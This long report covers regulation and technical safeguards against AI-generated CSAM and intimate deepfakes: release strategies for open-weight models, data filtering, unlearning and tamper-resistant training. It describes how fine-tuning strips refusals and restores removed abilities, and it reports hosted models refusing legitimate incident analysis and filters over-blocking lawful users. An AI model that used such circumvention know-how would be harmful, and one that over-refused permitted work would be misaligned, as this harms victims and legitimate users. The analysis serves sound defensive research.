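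Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. They must account for foreseeable attempts to get around them. The provider must also correct misuse that it observes or that others report, so from the first day it needs a reporting channel and people who can change the system.

A tool for making intimate images of consenting people needs a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the depicted person's consent. A checkbox for the uploader is unlikely to be enough, because an abuser can tick it too.

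The rules for open-weight models are less clear. The corrections the regulation calls for depend partly on how a provider distributes its system, and the regulation mentions open-source releases as an example. Providers don't have to do the impossible, such as recalling every copy. But it's unclear whether adding a ready-made adapter counts as a "significant technical modification". If it doesn't count, a developer would have to prevent misuse that takes outsiders a few minutes to set up. The Commission is accepting comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027.

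The American and British requirements apply mainly to platforms, so they matter most to a provider that also publishes what its users make.

| Law | Applies from | Needed before release | Needed after misuse appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, amended | 2 December 2026 | Reasonable and adequate safeguards against CSAM and non-consensual intimate images | Correction of observed or reported misuse |
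| UK Online Safety Act | March 2025 for illegal content | A new risk assessment before any significant change to a platform, and steps to keep illegal content from users | Swift removal, now within 48 hours for intimate images |
| US Take It Down Act | 19 May 2025 for people who publish, 19 May 2026 for platforms | A way to receive and act on removal requests | Removal within 48 hours of a valid report |

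British law requires platforms to assess risks before making a significant change. Building an image generator into a social network is such a change, and Ofcom set out to determine, among other questions, whether X had done a proper assessment. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

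British ministers also promised in January 2026 to use the Crime and Policing Bill to make supplying a nudification tool a crime. Such an offence would apply to the toolmaker even if no platform displayed the results. American states have their own laws on sexual deepfakes, such as Arkansas's Act 827 of 2025. A provider with users across the United States needs to check whether each state's law covers making an image, sharing it or supplying the tool.

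### How much is enough?

Critics can fairly object that "reasonable and adequate" is vague. In OpenAI's tests, 0.52 percent of the sexual prompts got past every safeguard, and the European regulation gives no figure for judging whether that is good enough. The same rate could mean five forbidden images a day on a small service and 5,000 on a large one. A company may learn whether it complied only when a regulator investigates.

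A company that can't tell what the law prohibits will probably block more than it has to. The European Union regulation describes its limits on expression as closely tailored because they cover only realistic pictures of identifiable people, allow consent and require only reasonable measures from general systems. But false refusals may still block some lawful uses by artists, sex educators and adult performers.

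If lawmakers had written a precise list of required safeguards in 2022, it might have covered explicit words in a prompt but missed the editing of ordinary photographs. Companies could have followed the list and still released a dangerous product. A standard that refers to the state of the art can become stricter without another four-year wait, but it leaves providers with some uncertainty.

A provider can reduce that uncertainty by keeping dated records from before launch. These should include its forecast of misuse, the safeguards it considered, its reasons for rejecting any, and test results showing which harmful requests got through and which legitimate ones the system refused. The word "demonstrably" in the regulation makes such records valuable, because a company that tested nothing will find it hard to show that its safeguards worked.

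## Choosing who gets access, and in what form

A provider should decide who gets access before it designs any other safeguard, because filters, suspensions and later corrections work only on a hosted model. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that a company can release a closed model's weights later but can't take them back once they are out.

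### Two early choices

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could extend a single sentence into a plausible page of text. The company worried that people would use it for fake news and spam, so it published only the smallest of four versions and released the others in stages. The largest came out 264 days after the announcement, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026). Two recent Brown University graduates had already released a substitute, their own model of the same size, that August.

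OpenAI said in November 2019 that it had found no strong evidence of misuse. The staged release may have helped by giving people time to prepare, or GPT-2's text may have been too poor to be worth misusing. The second explanation seems more likely, because no wave of misuse followed even after anyone could download the largest version. DC Weekly, the Russian propaganda site, switched to AI only in 2023, and it used the much stronger GPT-3. The Brown graduates' model is a more useful lesson because it shows that OpenAI could delay access to this ability for only about six months.

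In 2022, two companies made opposite choices about access to image generators of similar ability. OpenAI kept DALL-E 2 on its own computers. According to Kamachee and colleagues, besides using filters, OpenAI required users to register, confirm an email address and state what they intended to do. It also suspended suspicious accounts and updated the system as problems appeared. Researchers still got some sexual images out of it, but apparently nobody used it to make intimate fakes on a large scale.

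Stability AI also ran a test with a limited group before it published Stable Diffusion's weights, but the testers reportedly did not look for intimate imagery. Undressing websites followed, and Graphika also found 52 Telegram groups for such services, with at least a million users. The two models also differed in their training data and filters, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of how they were released. But only OpenAI could keep improving its safeguards for every user after release.

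Hosting a model doesn't prevent misuse that the provider permits. In November 2025, before edited photographs flooded X, Kamachee and colleagues measured how often xAI's video generator, Grok Imagine, came up in sexual forums on Reddit. It accounted for 12.7 percent of the sexual results in their sample. xAI ran the model on its own computers and could have blocked sexual videos, but it had deliberately allowed them.

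### What each control stops

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes potential misusers by six attributes: technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and persistence. Zhang had weapons and cyberattacks in mind, but the list is useful for other misuse too. A teenager who wants a fake nude of a classmate may have none of the six, while a fraud gang has money and organisation, and a state hacking unit has all six. Providers rarely publish how many misusers each access control stops, so one has to judge the controls largely from individual cases.

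A waiting list works best against impulsive misuse, because someone who is angry with a classmate tonight won't get in for weeks. It doesn't stop people who are willing to wait, but it keeps the number of harmful outputs low while staff learn what people try to do. The bigger danger is that the provider becomes overconfident after seeing no misuse in the first stage. If 1,000 people use a model for two weeks, and each has a one in 100,000 chance of misusing it on any given day, the provider has only a 13 percent chance of seeing even one case. People who sign up early may also be enthusiasts who behave better than most users, and the kind of copying that happened on X is unlikely to start in such a small group.

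Identity checks range from confirming an email address to comparing a passport with a live photograph. They deter people who are afraid of being traced. They also make suspensions more effective, because a banned user can't return for free under a new name. For someone who buys accounts, the cost of misuse is roughly

cost per harmful output = price of a new account / harmful outputs before suspension

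In a hypothetical example, an account that needs only an email address costs an abuser 10 cents and produces 200 harmful outputs before the provider notices, so each output costs a twentieth of a cent. Requiring a verified account that costs $30 raises the cost per output to 15 cents, and catching that account after ten outputs raises it to $3. The identity check multiplies the cost by 300 and faster detection multiplies it by another 20, so a provider that pays for identity checks but not for monitoring loses much of the benefit.

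Stolen accounts get around that calculation. The attacker in Anthropic's report who used a victim's key for three weeks paid nothing, and the NCSC has found attackers buying access from illegal resellers. A provider therefore needs to notice when activity on a long-standing account suddenly changes. Identity checks also shut out some legitimate users who lack documents, and they leave the provider with sensitive records to protect.

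Usage limits help against misuse that requires many outputs. With a cap of 100 messages a day per account, the scam gang from the earlier example would need 34 accounts to write its 100,000 messages in a month. Someone who wants one picture of a colleague would never reach the cap. A limit on a narrower action, such as how many different people's photographs one account can upload in a day, might catch more misuse. Charging for access also reduces use, as it did when X put Grok's image tools behind a subscription.

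Many of the people who make intimate fakes are minors with little technical skill, according to Kamachee and colleagues, so an age check on an image editor could stop a good share of those who target classmates. On a chatbot, an age check lets the provider treat a 14-year-old differently from an adult. However, a child can use a parent's account, and adult abusers pass easily. Ofcom fined a nudification site for lacking age checks, but even with perfect checks, men could still use such a site to make fake nudes of women.

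Programmes for verified users give stronger abilities only to people whose identity and purpose the provider has checked. They help legitimate users whom filters wrongly block, such as people investigating an attack, who have to send the model the same commands that the attacker used. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face. Commey recounts that the company's response team first tried to analyse the attack with leading hosted models, which refused because the material contained real attack commands. The team then analysed more than 17,000 recorded events with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own computers.

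Commey suggests that providers could arrange emergency access for identified responders, with each authorisation tied to one case and recorded in tamper-evident logs. These programmes fail when someone steals a member's credentials or a member misuses the access. They also leave out defenders the provider doesn't know about, such as volunteers who maintain a small but widely used piece of software.

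Licences mainly restrain organisations that have something to lose in court. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence explicitly prohibited it. Kamachee and colleagues' comparison of ten video models offers rough evidence that a prohibition does little by itself. The licence for Stable Video Diffusion has two sections forbidding non-consensual intimate imagery, but the model accounted for 46 percent of the search results in sexual forums on Reddit and 24 percent in ordinary ones. Wan 2.x, whose licence doesn't mention such imagery, had a smaller share in both. A licence may still be worth writing, since it gives the provider grounds to sue a company that builds an undressing app and gives a model-sharing site a reason to remove one.

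### Which people a restriction delays

All of these controls buy time, which is useful only if misusers lose more of it than defenders do. Commey models this for a company whose new model is useful for both attack and defence. Restricting the model delays only people who can't get a substitute. In Commey's illustrative figures, skilled adversaries find one at a rate of 0.95 a year, an average wait of about 13 months, and ordinary defenders at a rate of 0.70, an average of about 17 months. If the chance of finding one stays constant over time, then

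share still without a substitute after t years = e^(−rate × t)

After a year, 50 percent of the defenders would still lack a substitute, compared with 39 percent of the skilled adversaries, so open release on the first day would have helped a larger share of the defenders. But it would also have helped nearly all the opportunists, people who will misuse a model if it is easy but won't look for another one.

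A defender-first window tries to help the defenders without helping the other two groups. Selected defenders get the model immediately, and the public gets it after T years. If defenders put protection in place at a rate of m a year and adversaries find substitutes at a rate of s, the chance that a given defender finishes before either the adversaries or the public get the ability is

m / (m + s) × (1 − e^(−(m + s)T))

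The fraction m / (m + s) is the chance that the defender would beat the adversary if the window never closed. The second part accounts for the window closing. For m = 4, s = 0.95 and a three-month window, the fraction is 0.81 and the second part is 0.71, so the defender's chance is 57 percent.

| Defenders' average time to deploy | Adversaries' average time to a substitute | Window | Chance that defenders finish first |
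|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months (m = 4) | 13 months (s = 0.95) | 3 months | 57% |
| 3 months (m = 4) | 6 months (s = 2) | 3 months | 52% |
| 3 months (m = 4) | 13 months (s = 0.95) | 6 months | 74% |
| 6 weeks (m = 8) | 13 months (s = 0.95) | 3 months | 80% |
| 5 months (m = 2.5) | 13 months (s = 0.95) | 3 months | 42% |

If adversaries find substitutes twice as fast, the chance falls by only about five percentage points here, because a three-month window usually closes before they succeed. Even with no substitutes, the chance would be 63 percent. Helping defenders work twice as fast raises the chance more than doubling the window does, and it doesn't delay public release. The last row uses Commey's figure for deployment, which is less optimistic. Commey recommends tying public release to milestones such as tested patches and protected systems, and the table supports this because the same three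 months can give very different results.

The formula assumes that the provider keeps to the announced date, nobody leaks the model, every fix works, and a substitute is either good enough or useless. It also assumes that adversaries are as likely to find a substitute in the first week as in any later week. None of the rates come from measurements.

Commey also compares four policies: permanent control, a defender-first window, open weights with default safeguards, and open weights with minimal restrictions. Over 2,048 combinations of assumptions, open weights with safeguards ranked first in 43.6 percent, the defender-first window in 31.3 percent, permanent control in 18.3 percent, and open weights with minimal restrictions in 6.8 percent. These percentages depend on the ranges Commey chose for the assumptions, so they aren't probabilities. With wider ranges, permanent control ranked first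 in 32.3 percent and open weights with safeguards in 33.4 percent.

Open release does best when skilled adversaries find substitutes quickly, many independent defenders can turn access into protection, and opportunistic misuse is mild. In the clearest case, a hostile state already has an equally good model. Restriction then takes nothing away from that state, and open release with safeguards ranks above control if

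added defence + other benefits − added misuse > r × one-off loss

where the left side is per year, r is the discount rate and the one-off loss reflects the fact that nobody can recall the weights. With Commey's r of 0.35, a loss of 10 units would require a net benefit of more than 3.5 units a year.

The argument for giving defenders broad access applies much better to hacking than to image editors that can undress people. Hardly anyone defends against fake nudes by making them, and many of the people who misuse these editors are opportunists. In Commey's results, permanent control ranked first in 38.2 percent of the combinations with the most opportunistic misuse, but in only 2.5 percent of those with the least.

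### How far behind open-weight models are

One source of substitutes is the next good open-weight model. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research institute Epoch AI, reported that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model at hacking, scored where the leading closed models had scored six to seven months earlier. In July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), had put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the gap had broadly held.

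The gap in general ability looks smaller. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached an open-weight model's score. On 3 December, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and its gap grew only because another 29 days had passed.

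The measured lag of open models also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on the public ones and eight to ten months on the private ones. Developers can train a model on a public test's questions, even unintentionally.

These figures measure the lag in benchmark scores, which can be longer or shorter than the time an adversary needs to find a substitute, so putting one into Commey's formula could give a result that is too high or too low. For example, a wait of 93 days corresponds to s = 3.9, which would lower the 57 percent to 44.

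Some adversaries may steal access to a restricted model or use a weaker, cheaper one instead of waiting for an equally capable alternative. Commey cites AISI's estimate that one long hacking exercise cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, at advertised prices. An attacker could therefore make about 71 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Anthropic's.

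Other adversaries need longer than the lag alone, because the largest models are expensive to run. The developer of Kimi K3 recommends running it on at least 64 specialised chips. Attackers may also need time to build tools around a model or learn how to use it.

Another problem is that Commey assumes each adversary finds a substitute independently, whereas the release of an open-weight model gives one to everyone on the same day. If that release is certain to happen in six months, it doesn't affect a three-month window, and the defenders' chance is 63 percent. But withholding the restricted model for three more months after the release would add nothing to the head start.

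### A head start for defenders in 2026

Anthropic tried a defender-first release with Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026. The company considered it the first model that could build sophisticated attacks on software from start to finish without human help, and initially gave it only to selected defenders through Project Glasswing. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Within about five months, anyone who could run GLM-5.3 had access to similar abilities. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai, but the results from Epoch AI and AISI also suggest that such a head start lasts months rather than years.

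Defenders found the 10,000 vulnerabilities but did not necessarily fix them. If fixes take three months on average to reach users and the waits vary as in Commey's model, 81 percent of them would arrive within five months, leaving about 1,900 flaws open. If the average is six months, more than 4,300 would remain. Both estimates assume that defenders found every flaw on the first day, so the real number would be higher, and an attacker may need only one open flaw.

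Publishing a fix can help attackers before it helps users. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, studied fixes to the Firefox browser that its developer, Mozilla, had published but not yet sent to users. The AI model GLM-5.3 turned them into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. Defenders should count a flaw as fixed only when users have the update, and software makers should ship each fix as soon as possible after publishing it.

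Finding many flaws at once can also slow repairs. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of critical vulnerabilities disclosed in October 2026 and cites a report that the people who respond to attacks were under strain. In Commey's terms, m may fall just when the model is finding the most flaws. In July the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearing house meant to check reports of flaws found with AI and pass them to the right defenders. Commey notes that the announcement gave no figures on how quickly anyone repairs the flaws. Project Glasswing is good evidence that selected defenders can find many flaws in a few months, but much weaker evidence of how many people were safer by the end.

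### If somebody else will release it anyway

The obvious objection to restricting access is that it achieves nothing while other companies publish comparable models without safeguards, because a state hacking unit that can't get one model will use another. In June, Uren (2026) made this argument about Anthropic's restricted model in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*. Test results support it. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or potentially dangerous biology tasks it received in tests.

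Kamachee and colleagues call this the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument and reject it for intimate imagery. Their main reply is that small obstacles put off casual misusers, even if determined ones get past them. They cite research that concluded that removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14 percent, even though anyone who tries hard enough can still find a pirated film. Piracy is a different activity, so we can't use that figure to estimate how many teenagers would give up on making a fake, but it does show that people often settle for what is convenient.

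The objection is also weak for a company that is the first to release a capability. An early release can shape what others build for years, so the company can't excuse it by pointing to models that came later. LAION-5B, the collection of web images behind Stable Diffusion, came out in March 2022. Researchers found CSAM in it in December 2023, and a cleaned version followed in August 2024. By then, developers had trained models on the original, and people still use those models.

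If ten firms each decide that restraint is pointless because the other nine will release, all ten will release. A company that relies on this argument should have to name the substitute and show that the likely misusers can use it. This may be easy to show for a hostile state. But if the misuser is a 15-year-old with a phone, an open-weight model that needs a powerful graphics card is hardly a substitute for a free button in an app, although an undressing website might be.

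### What open weights are good for

Restrictions also prevent useful work, because open weights let people do things they can't do with a hosted model. A hospital can process patient records without sending them to another company. Researchers can study a model's internal workings, which a programming interface usually hides, and check its developer's claims. Tse and colleagues add that communities can adapt a model to a language that a commercial provider would ignore. Their framework comes from Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.ai, which has an interest in open release, but AISI also lists private hosting, adaptation and safety research among the benefits.

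Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives some examples. A New Zealand broadcaster is developing speech software for te reo Māori, the Māori language, although hardly any company could profit from it. In East Africa, farmers can photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis offline because the model runs on the phone. A public consortium in Switzerland trained a national model and published its weights, data and training code. Hugging Face's response to the break-in is another example, since the team could turn to an open-weight model when the hosted ones refused.

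These benefits are harder to quantify. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of what advanced open-weight models contribute to the economy, so they had to infer it from research on open science and ordinary open-source software. The examples still matter to a release decision because a company may be tempted to overlook them. Commey points out that controlled access protects subscription revenue whether or not it makes anyone safer. A company may also be tempted in the other direction, because publishing a model can attract customers while other people are harmed by its misuse.

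Many of the benefits of open weights don't require a company to publish its newest model on the first day. It can run the model as a service, watch what people try to do with it, and publish the weights once it knows which abilities cause trouble. Kamachee and colleagues recommend this kind of staging, but they found no mention of it in the technical reports for the ten open-weight video models they examined. A developer can also often keep what makes open weights valuable and leave out the ability that worries it most, provided it does so before anyone downloads the file. The cassava model, for example, doesn't need to be able to generate images of naked people.

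## Removing abilities from the model before release

Anyone who runs a private copy of an open-weight model can switch off a separate filter, so lasting protection has to be built into the weights. A filter is still worth including, because most businesses that build honest products on the model will probably leave it on.

Removing abilities helps with hosted models too. If an output filter misses one forbidden picture in a hundred, far fewer will reach users when the model seldom produces them.

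A developer can leave an ability out by filtering the training data, suppress it afterwards through unlearning, or train the finished model so that the ability is hard to restore through fine-tuning.

### How the methods work

To filter data, a developer chooses a concept to remove, defines it, runs a detector over the dataset, deletes what the detector flags and trains a model from scratch on the rest. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) that a developer may discover only at the end of a long training run that the filter didn't work, and may then have to start again.

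Choosing which concept to remove is hard because image models can combine things they have seen only separately. A model trained on ordinary pictures of children and on adult pornography may be able to produce CSAM even if its training data contained none. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) concludes that a developer has to remove at least one of these two kinds of picture. The child-safety groups Thorn and All Tech Is Human recommend removing children from any dataset that includes adult sexual content, and companies including OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow their recommendations. One earlier research team removed every picture of a person. Their model then produced no people, which made it safe but of little use to most customers.

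Unlearning starts from a finished model. The developer collects examples of what the model should forget and what it should keep, then trains it to do badly on the first set without getting worse on the second. A well-known version called circuit breaking changes the model's *activations*, the numbers that its layers pass to one another while processing a request. On the examples to keep, training holds the activations close to their original values. On the examples to forget, it pushes them until they are at right angles to the originals. If the original activations are a₁, a₂ and so on, and the new ones are b₁, b₂ and so on, the target is

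a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + a₃b₃ + … = 0

This is meant to scramble whatever the model had worked out about the forbidden subject.

Tamper-resistant training is meant to stop people from restoring an ability the developer has removed. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) describes two versions. In one, called TAR, the developer repeatedly simulates a harmful fine-tuning attack, measures how harmful the model has become, and adjusts the pre-attack weights so that the same attack would achieve less. The other, SEAM, links harmful and harmless tasks so that training the model to do better at the harmful ones damages its general ability, leaving the attacker with a model that performs poorly on both.

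### How many requests it takes

No developer can prove that a model will never produce a forbidden picture, because nobody can try every possible request. Creţu and colleagues therefore define difficulty as the number of requests someone needs for a good chance of success, which they set at 95 percent. If one request succeeds with probability r, then

chance of at least one success in n requests = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

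| Chance that one request succeeds (r) | Requests needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 14 |
| 0.05 | 59 |
| 0.01 | 299 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 |

When r is small, the number of requests needed is about 3/r, so if success becomes ten times rarer, someone needs about ten times as many. The formula treats requests as independent, so a person who learns from failed attempts will need fewer.

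A 99 percent failure rate sounds reassuring, but 299 requests at ten seconds each take only 50 minutes. Creţu and colleagues suggest setting a minimum for the total time:

time to succeed = time to alter the model + time per image × requests needed

They give 20 years as an example of a suitable minimum. At ten seconds an image, someone would have to make 63 million requests, so r could be no higher than about one in 21 million. With an open-weight model, the time it takes to alter the model matters more, because fine-tuning can raise r again. Creţu and colleagues think a defence should make altering the model about as much work as training a new one.

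### Removing children from the training data

Creţu and colleagues tested this defence by trying to remove all children from the data. They compared more than 20 automatic detectors, using 10,000 captioned pictures of people that human annotators had labelled. The best detector combined the picture with its caption and found 93.9 percent of the pictures with children, but it also flagged 35 percent of the pictures without children. If 7 percent of a billion pictures showed children, a detector with this accuracy would miss about 4.3 million of them.

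The researchers then trained image models from scratch on two datasets, each with and without filtering. In the smaller dataset, of 2.3 million pictures, the filter removed 27 percent and left an estimated 9,800 that showed children. In the larger one, of 34.3 million, it left about 519,000 such pictures.

Making CSAM to test the models would have been illegal and wrong, so the researchers measured how hard it was to get a picture of a child wearing glasses. Glasses stood in for sexual content because they also change how a person looks, and the training data still contained them. Human raters judged whether each picture showed a child wearing glasses.

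For a 95 percent chance of success, someone needed 12 requests with the filtered model trained on the smaller dataset, which corresponds to an r of about 0.23, and nine with the one trained on the larger dataset. More systematic attempts reduced these figures to nine and seven. Filtering made the pictures harder to get, and the children in them looked seven or eight years older on average, but a dozen requests take only a few minutes.

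Fine-tuning nearly eliminated even that protection. It took one more request with the filtered model trained on the smaller dataset than with its unfiltered counterpart, and no more with the other filtered model. The difference in apparent age shrank to about three years. Filtering also had no measurable effect on whether a model could learn a particular child's face, so it did not protect a child whose photographs an abuser already had.

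A better detector would not solve the fine-tuning problem. To imitate a perfect filter, the researchers took a version of Stable Diffusion from before November 2022 and asked it for a Pokémon character that first appeared that month. The model never produced the character, however the researchers described it. After fine-tuning, 87 of 100 pictures showed the character wearing glasses. A perfect filter may protect a hosted model well if users can't fine-tune it, but it can't stop someone who has the weights.

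Even an imperfect training-data filter may be useful on a hosted model if the provider has other safeguards. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model trained on unfiltered data produces a forbidden picture on 60 percent of attempts, one trained on filtered data does so on 22 percent, and an output filter catches 95 percent of those pictures. To have a 95 percent chance of getting at least one picture past the output filter, someone would need 99 requests with the first model and about 270 with the second. The extra requests give the provider more chances to notice and suspend the account. This assumes that the output filter's mistakes are random. If it always misses the same kind of picture, someone who finds that kind will need far fewer requests.

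Removing pictures of children from the training data also changed some ordinary pictures the models produced. The model trained on the larger dataset had more trouble generating playgrounds, presumably because most of its playground pictures had contained children. Mothers looked older in both filtered models. In the one trained on the larger dataset, women were more likely to appear in paintings or other stylised images than in photographs. A standard measure of image quality did not detect most of these changes because it averages over many subjects. A detector with fewer false alarms fixed some of these problems but caused others, so a developer should check related subjects one by one.

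A child wearing glasses is a simpler picture than most CSAM, so the experiment's figure of 12 requests may be too low for CSAM. Commercial datasets are much larger, however, so filtering would leave more pictures of children behind, which should make misuse easier. Creţu and colleagues also removed only pictures of children, but a developer could remove sexual content instead, or as well.

### Three versions of Stable Diffusion

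In November 2022, three months after its first release, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0, which it had trained on web images after using an automatic filter to remove adult material. Users complained, and the company seems to have resumed training on sexual content with its next major version, SDXL, in July 2023.

Kamachee and colleagues counted the models that people had derived from each version and shared on Civitai. The last column of the table is calculated from their counts and ratios.

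| Version | Sexual content in the training data | Sexual derivatives | Ratio of sexual to other derivatives | Other derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.x | Largely unfiltered | 37,075 | 0.49 | About 76,000 |
| 2.x | Filtered | 186 | 0.20 | About 930 |
| SDXL | Apparently included again | 19,015 | 0.69 | About 28,000 |

The pictures show the same pattern. Searches for three sexual terms returned at least 179,345 results for version 1.x, at least 300,000 for SDXL and only 128 for version 2.x. These figures cover sexual content in general, much of which may not depict real people.

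At first sight, filtering reduced sexual derivatives by more than 99 percent. But other derivatives fell almost as steeply. Between versions 1.x and 2.x, the number of sexual derivatives fell by a factor of 199, which is the product of two changes:

81 (fewer derivatives of other kinds) × 2.45 (a smaller ratio of sexual to other derivatives) ≈ 199

Most of the drop therefore reflects people abandoning version 2.x for every purpose. The filter may have caused much of that too. One Reddit user wrote that people had abandoned the version because it couldn't make sexual content. Another complained that it was poor at depicting celebrities and imitating artists, which a nudity filter wouldn't explain. Version 2.x also used a different component to process prompts, so the comparison can't isolate the filter's effect.

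The 186 derivatives are good evidence that the filtered model itself contributed little to misuse. They can't show that people made fewer sexual images, and they are much weaker evidence that filtering protected anyone, because version 1.x was still available and was an excellent substitute for people who would have misused the new version.

### A determined person and a community

Creţu and colleagues found that filtering hardly slowed someone down, while Kamachee and colleagues found that hardly anyone used the filtered model for sexual images. Both can be right because the experiment tested whether a person who keeps trying will succeed, while the counts on Civitai show which model people choose when they can have any of them.

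Suppose one free model produces what a user wants on half of all attempts and another on a fifth. By the formula, the first takes five requests for a 95 percent chance of success and the second takes 14. Nine more requests won't deter a determined abuser, but almost nobody would choose the second model while the first is available. A small difference in difficulty can therefore cause a large difference in adoption. Creţu and colleagues note that later research got sexually explicit images out of version 2.x, so it could make them, but other models were better at it.

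The order of release therefore matters. If Stability AI had filtered version 1.0, people who wanted sexual images would have had no equally good open-weight model to go back to in 2022. Enthusiasts would probably have eventually restored the ability by fine-tuning. Tse and colleagues warn that one modified copy can put a model without safeguards into many people's hands, so the work needs doing only once. But someone would have had to do it well enough to satisfy other users, and model-sharing sites would have had to host the result. Nobody can say how long that would have taken, but even a year's delay could have mattered to a child whose classmates were looking for a free tool.

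A developer's claim to have filtered a model's training data means little by itself. Alibaba reported in one sentence that it had filtered inappropriate content from the training data for Wan 2.1. The Wan family of models now dominates sexual video on Civitai. Kamachee and colleagues asked Alibaba for details about the filtering and got no reply.

### Dangerous knowledge in text models

Filtering has worked better against fine-tuning when the aim was to keep specialist knowledge out of a text model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried it with biology that could be relevant to weapons. Their filter first searched each document for terms from a list of suspicious words. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92 percent of the main dataset, went straight into the training data. The rest went through a small classifier, which selected the ones to remove.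 The whole filtering process took less than 1 percent of the computing needed to train the model. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more of the listed terms.

The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and tested them on harmless questions about topics close to dangerous subjects. When the models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, those trained on filtered data did no better than chance. Filtering did not measurably reduce their general knowledge.

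The filtered models then resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text. A step is one adjustment of the weights after a small batch of examples. O'Brien and colleagues report that this is more than ten times the resistance of the best methods applied after training. They also fine-tuned the models on unrelated encyclopedia text, as a customer with no harmful intent might. This quickly undid circuit breaking but did not restore the filtered knowledge.

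A model can still use information it never learned. When the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking helped with this, but no combination of defences withstood every attack they tried. They also tried teaching the models false biology, but this brought no clear benefit and often raised the filtered models' scores, possibly because even false documents made the models more familiar with the subject.

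Fine-tuning may restore a type of picture much more easily than expert knowledge because the necessary examples are easier to find. Ordinary photographs are widely available, while the expert material that O'Brien and colleagues used for fine-tuning came from a project that cost more than $200,000. Truly dangerous material would probably be even harder to assemble. If this explanation is right, filtering protects best when the missing knowledge is rare, and the protection will weaken if somebody publishes a good collection of it.

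Filtering also seems to work better on knowledge than on behaviour. Two other research teams removed toxic and other harmful text from training data, and the resulting models were sometimes easier to prompt into bad behaviour. One hypothesis, from O'Brien and colleagues, is that a model needs precise facts to explain a laboratory technique but hardly any to be rude or comply with a harmful request. Casper and colleagues add that filtering specialist topics has not always worked either. One team found it ineffective in gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Developers seldom disclose how much they removed, so it is hard to tell whether such a failure comes from the method or from a poor filter.

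The models in *Deep Ignorance* were small and much weaker than the leading open-weight models. A larger model may learn more from the few documents that a filter misses, or work out missing facts from harmless ones. Nobody yet knows how much stricter a filter would have to be to prevent this.

### What happens to unlearned abilities

Unlearning is much cheaper than training a new model, but the evidence that it works is weaker. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, November 2025) reported that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples could reverse unlearning. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (July 2026), a survey, reviews tests of several leading methods. The most thorough of these tests concluded that unlearning is about as fragile as ordinary refusal training, because both mostly hide knowledge rather than remove it.

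Hidden knowledge can come back by accident. *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) describes an image model that had unlearned Van Gogh's style but regained it after being fine-tuned on unrelated pictures. The paper proposes blocking the weight changes most likely to restore a removed concept, and doing so kept the style from returning. Preventing an accident is easier than stopping a person who wants the concept back, so this result is weak evidence that the method would prevent deliberate misuse.

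Researchers have also reported progress against deliberate fine-tuning. Kamachee and colleagues cite a 2025 method that let image models resist up to 2,500 steps of training on sexual content while still being able to learn from harmless pictures. Such claims need outside testing, because Casper and colleagues found that developers often report that their defences resist thousands of steps or more, while outside testers have found that the best defences last only several hundred.

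One reason for the gap is that a defence may work against the attack its inventors chose but fail when somebody changes the settings. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight text models, five of which had special defences, against nine kinds of tampering, trying many settings for each. They counted an attack as successful only if the model kept at least 90 percent of its score on a general knowledge test, since a model that agrees to everything but can no longer answer properly isn't very dangerous. Every model failed against at least one attack, reaching more than 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how fully and convincingly it answered harmful requests.

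These tests used models that could answer but had been trained to refuse. They give good reason to expect that someone will remove the refusals from any popular open-weight model. They don't show that tampering can supply knowledge a model never had, so they don't contradict the results of *Deep Ignorance*.

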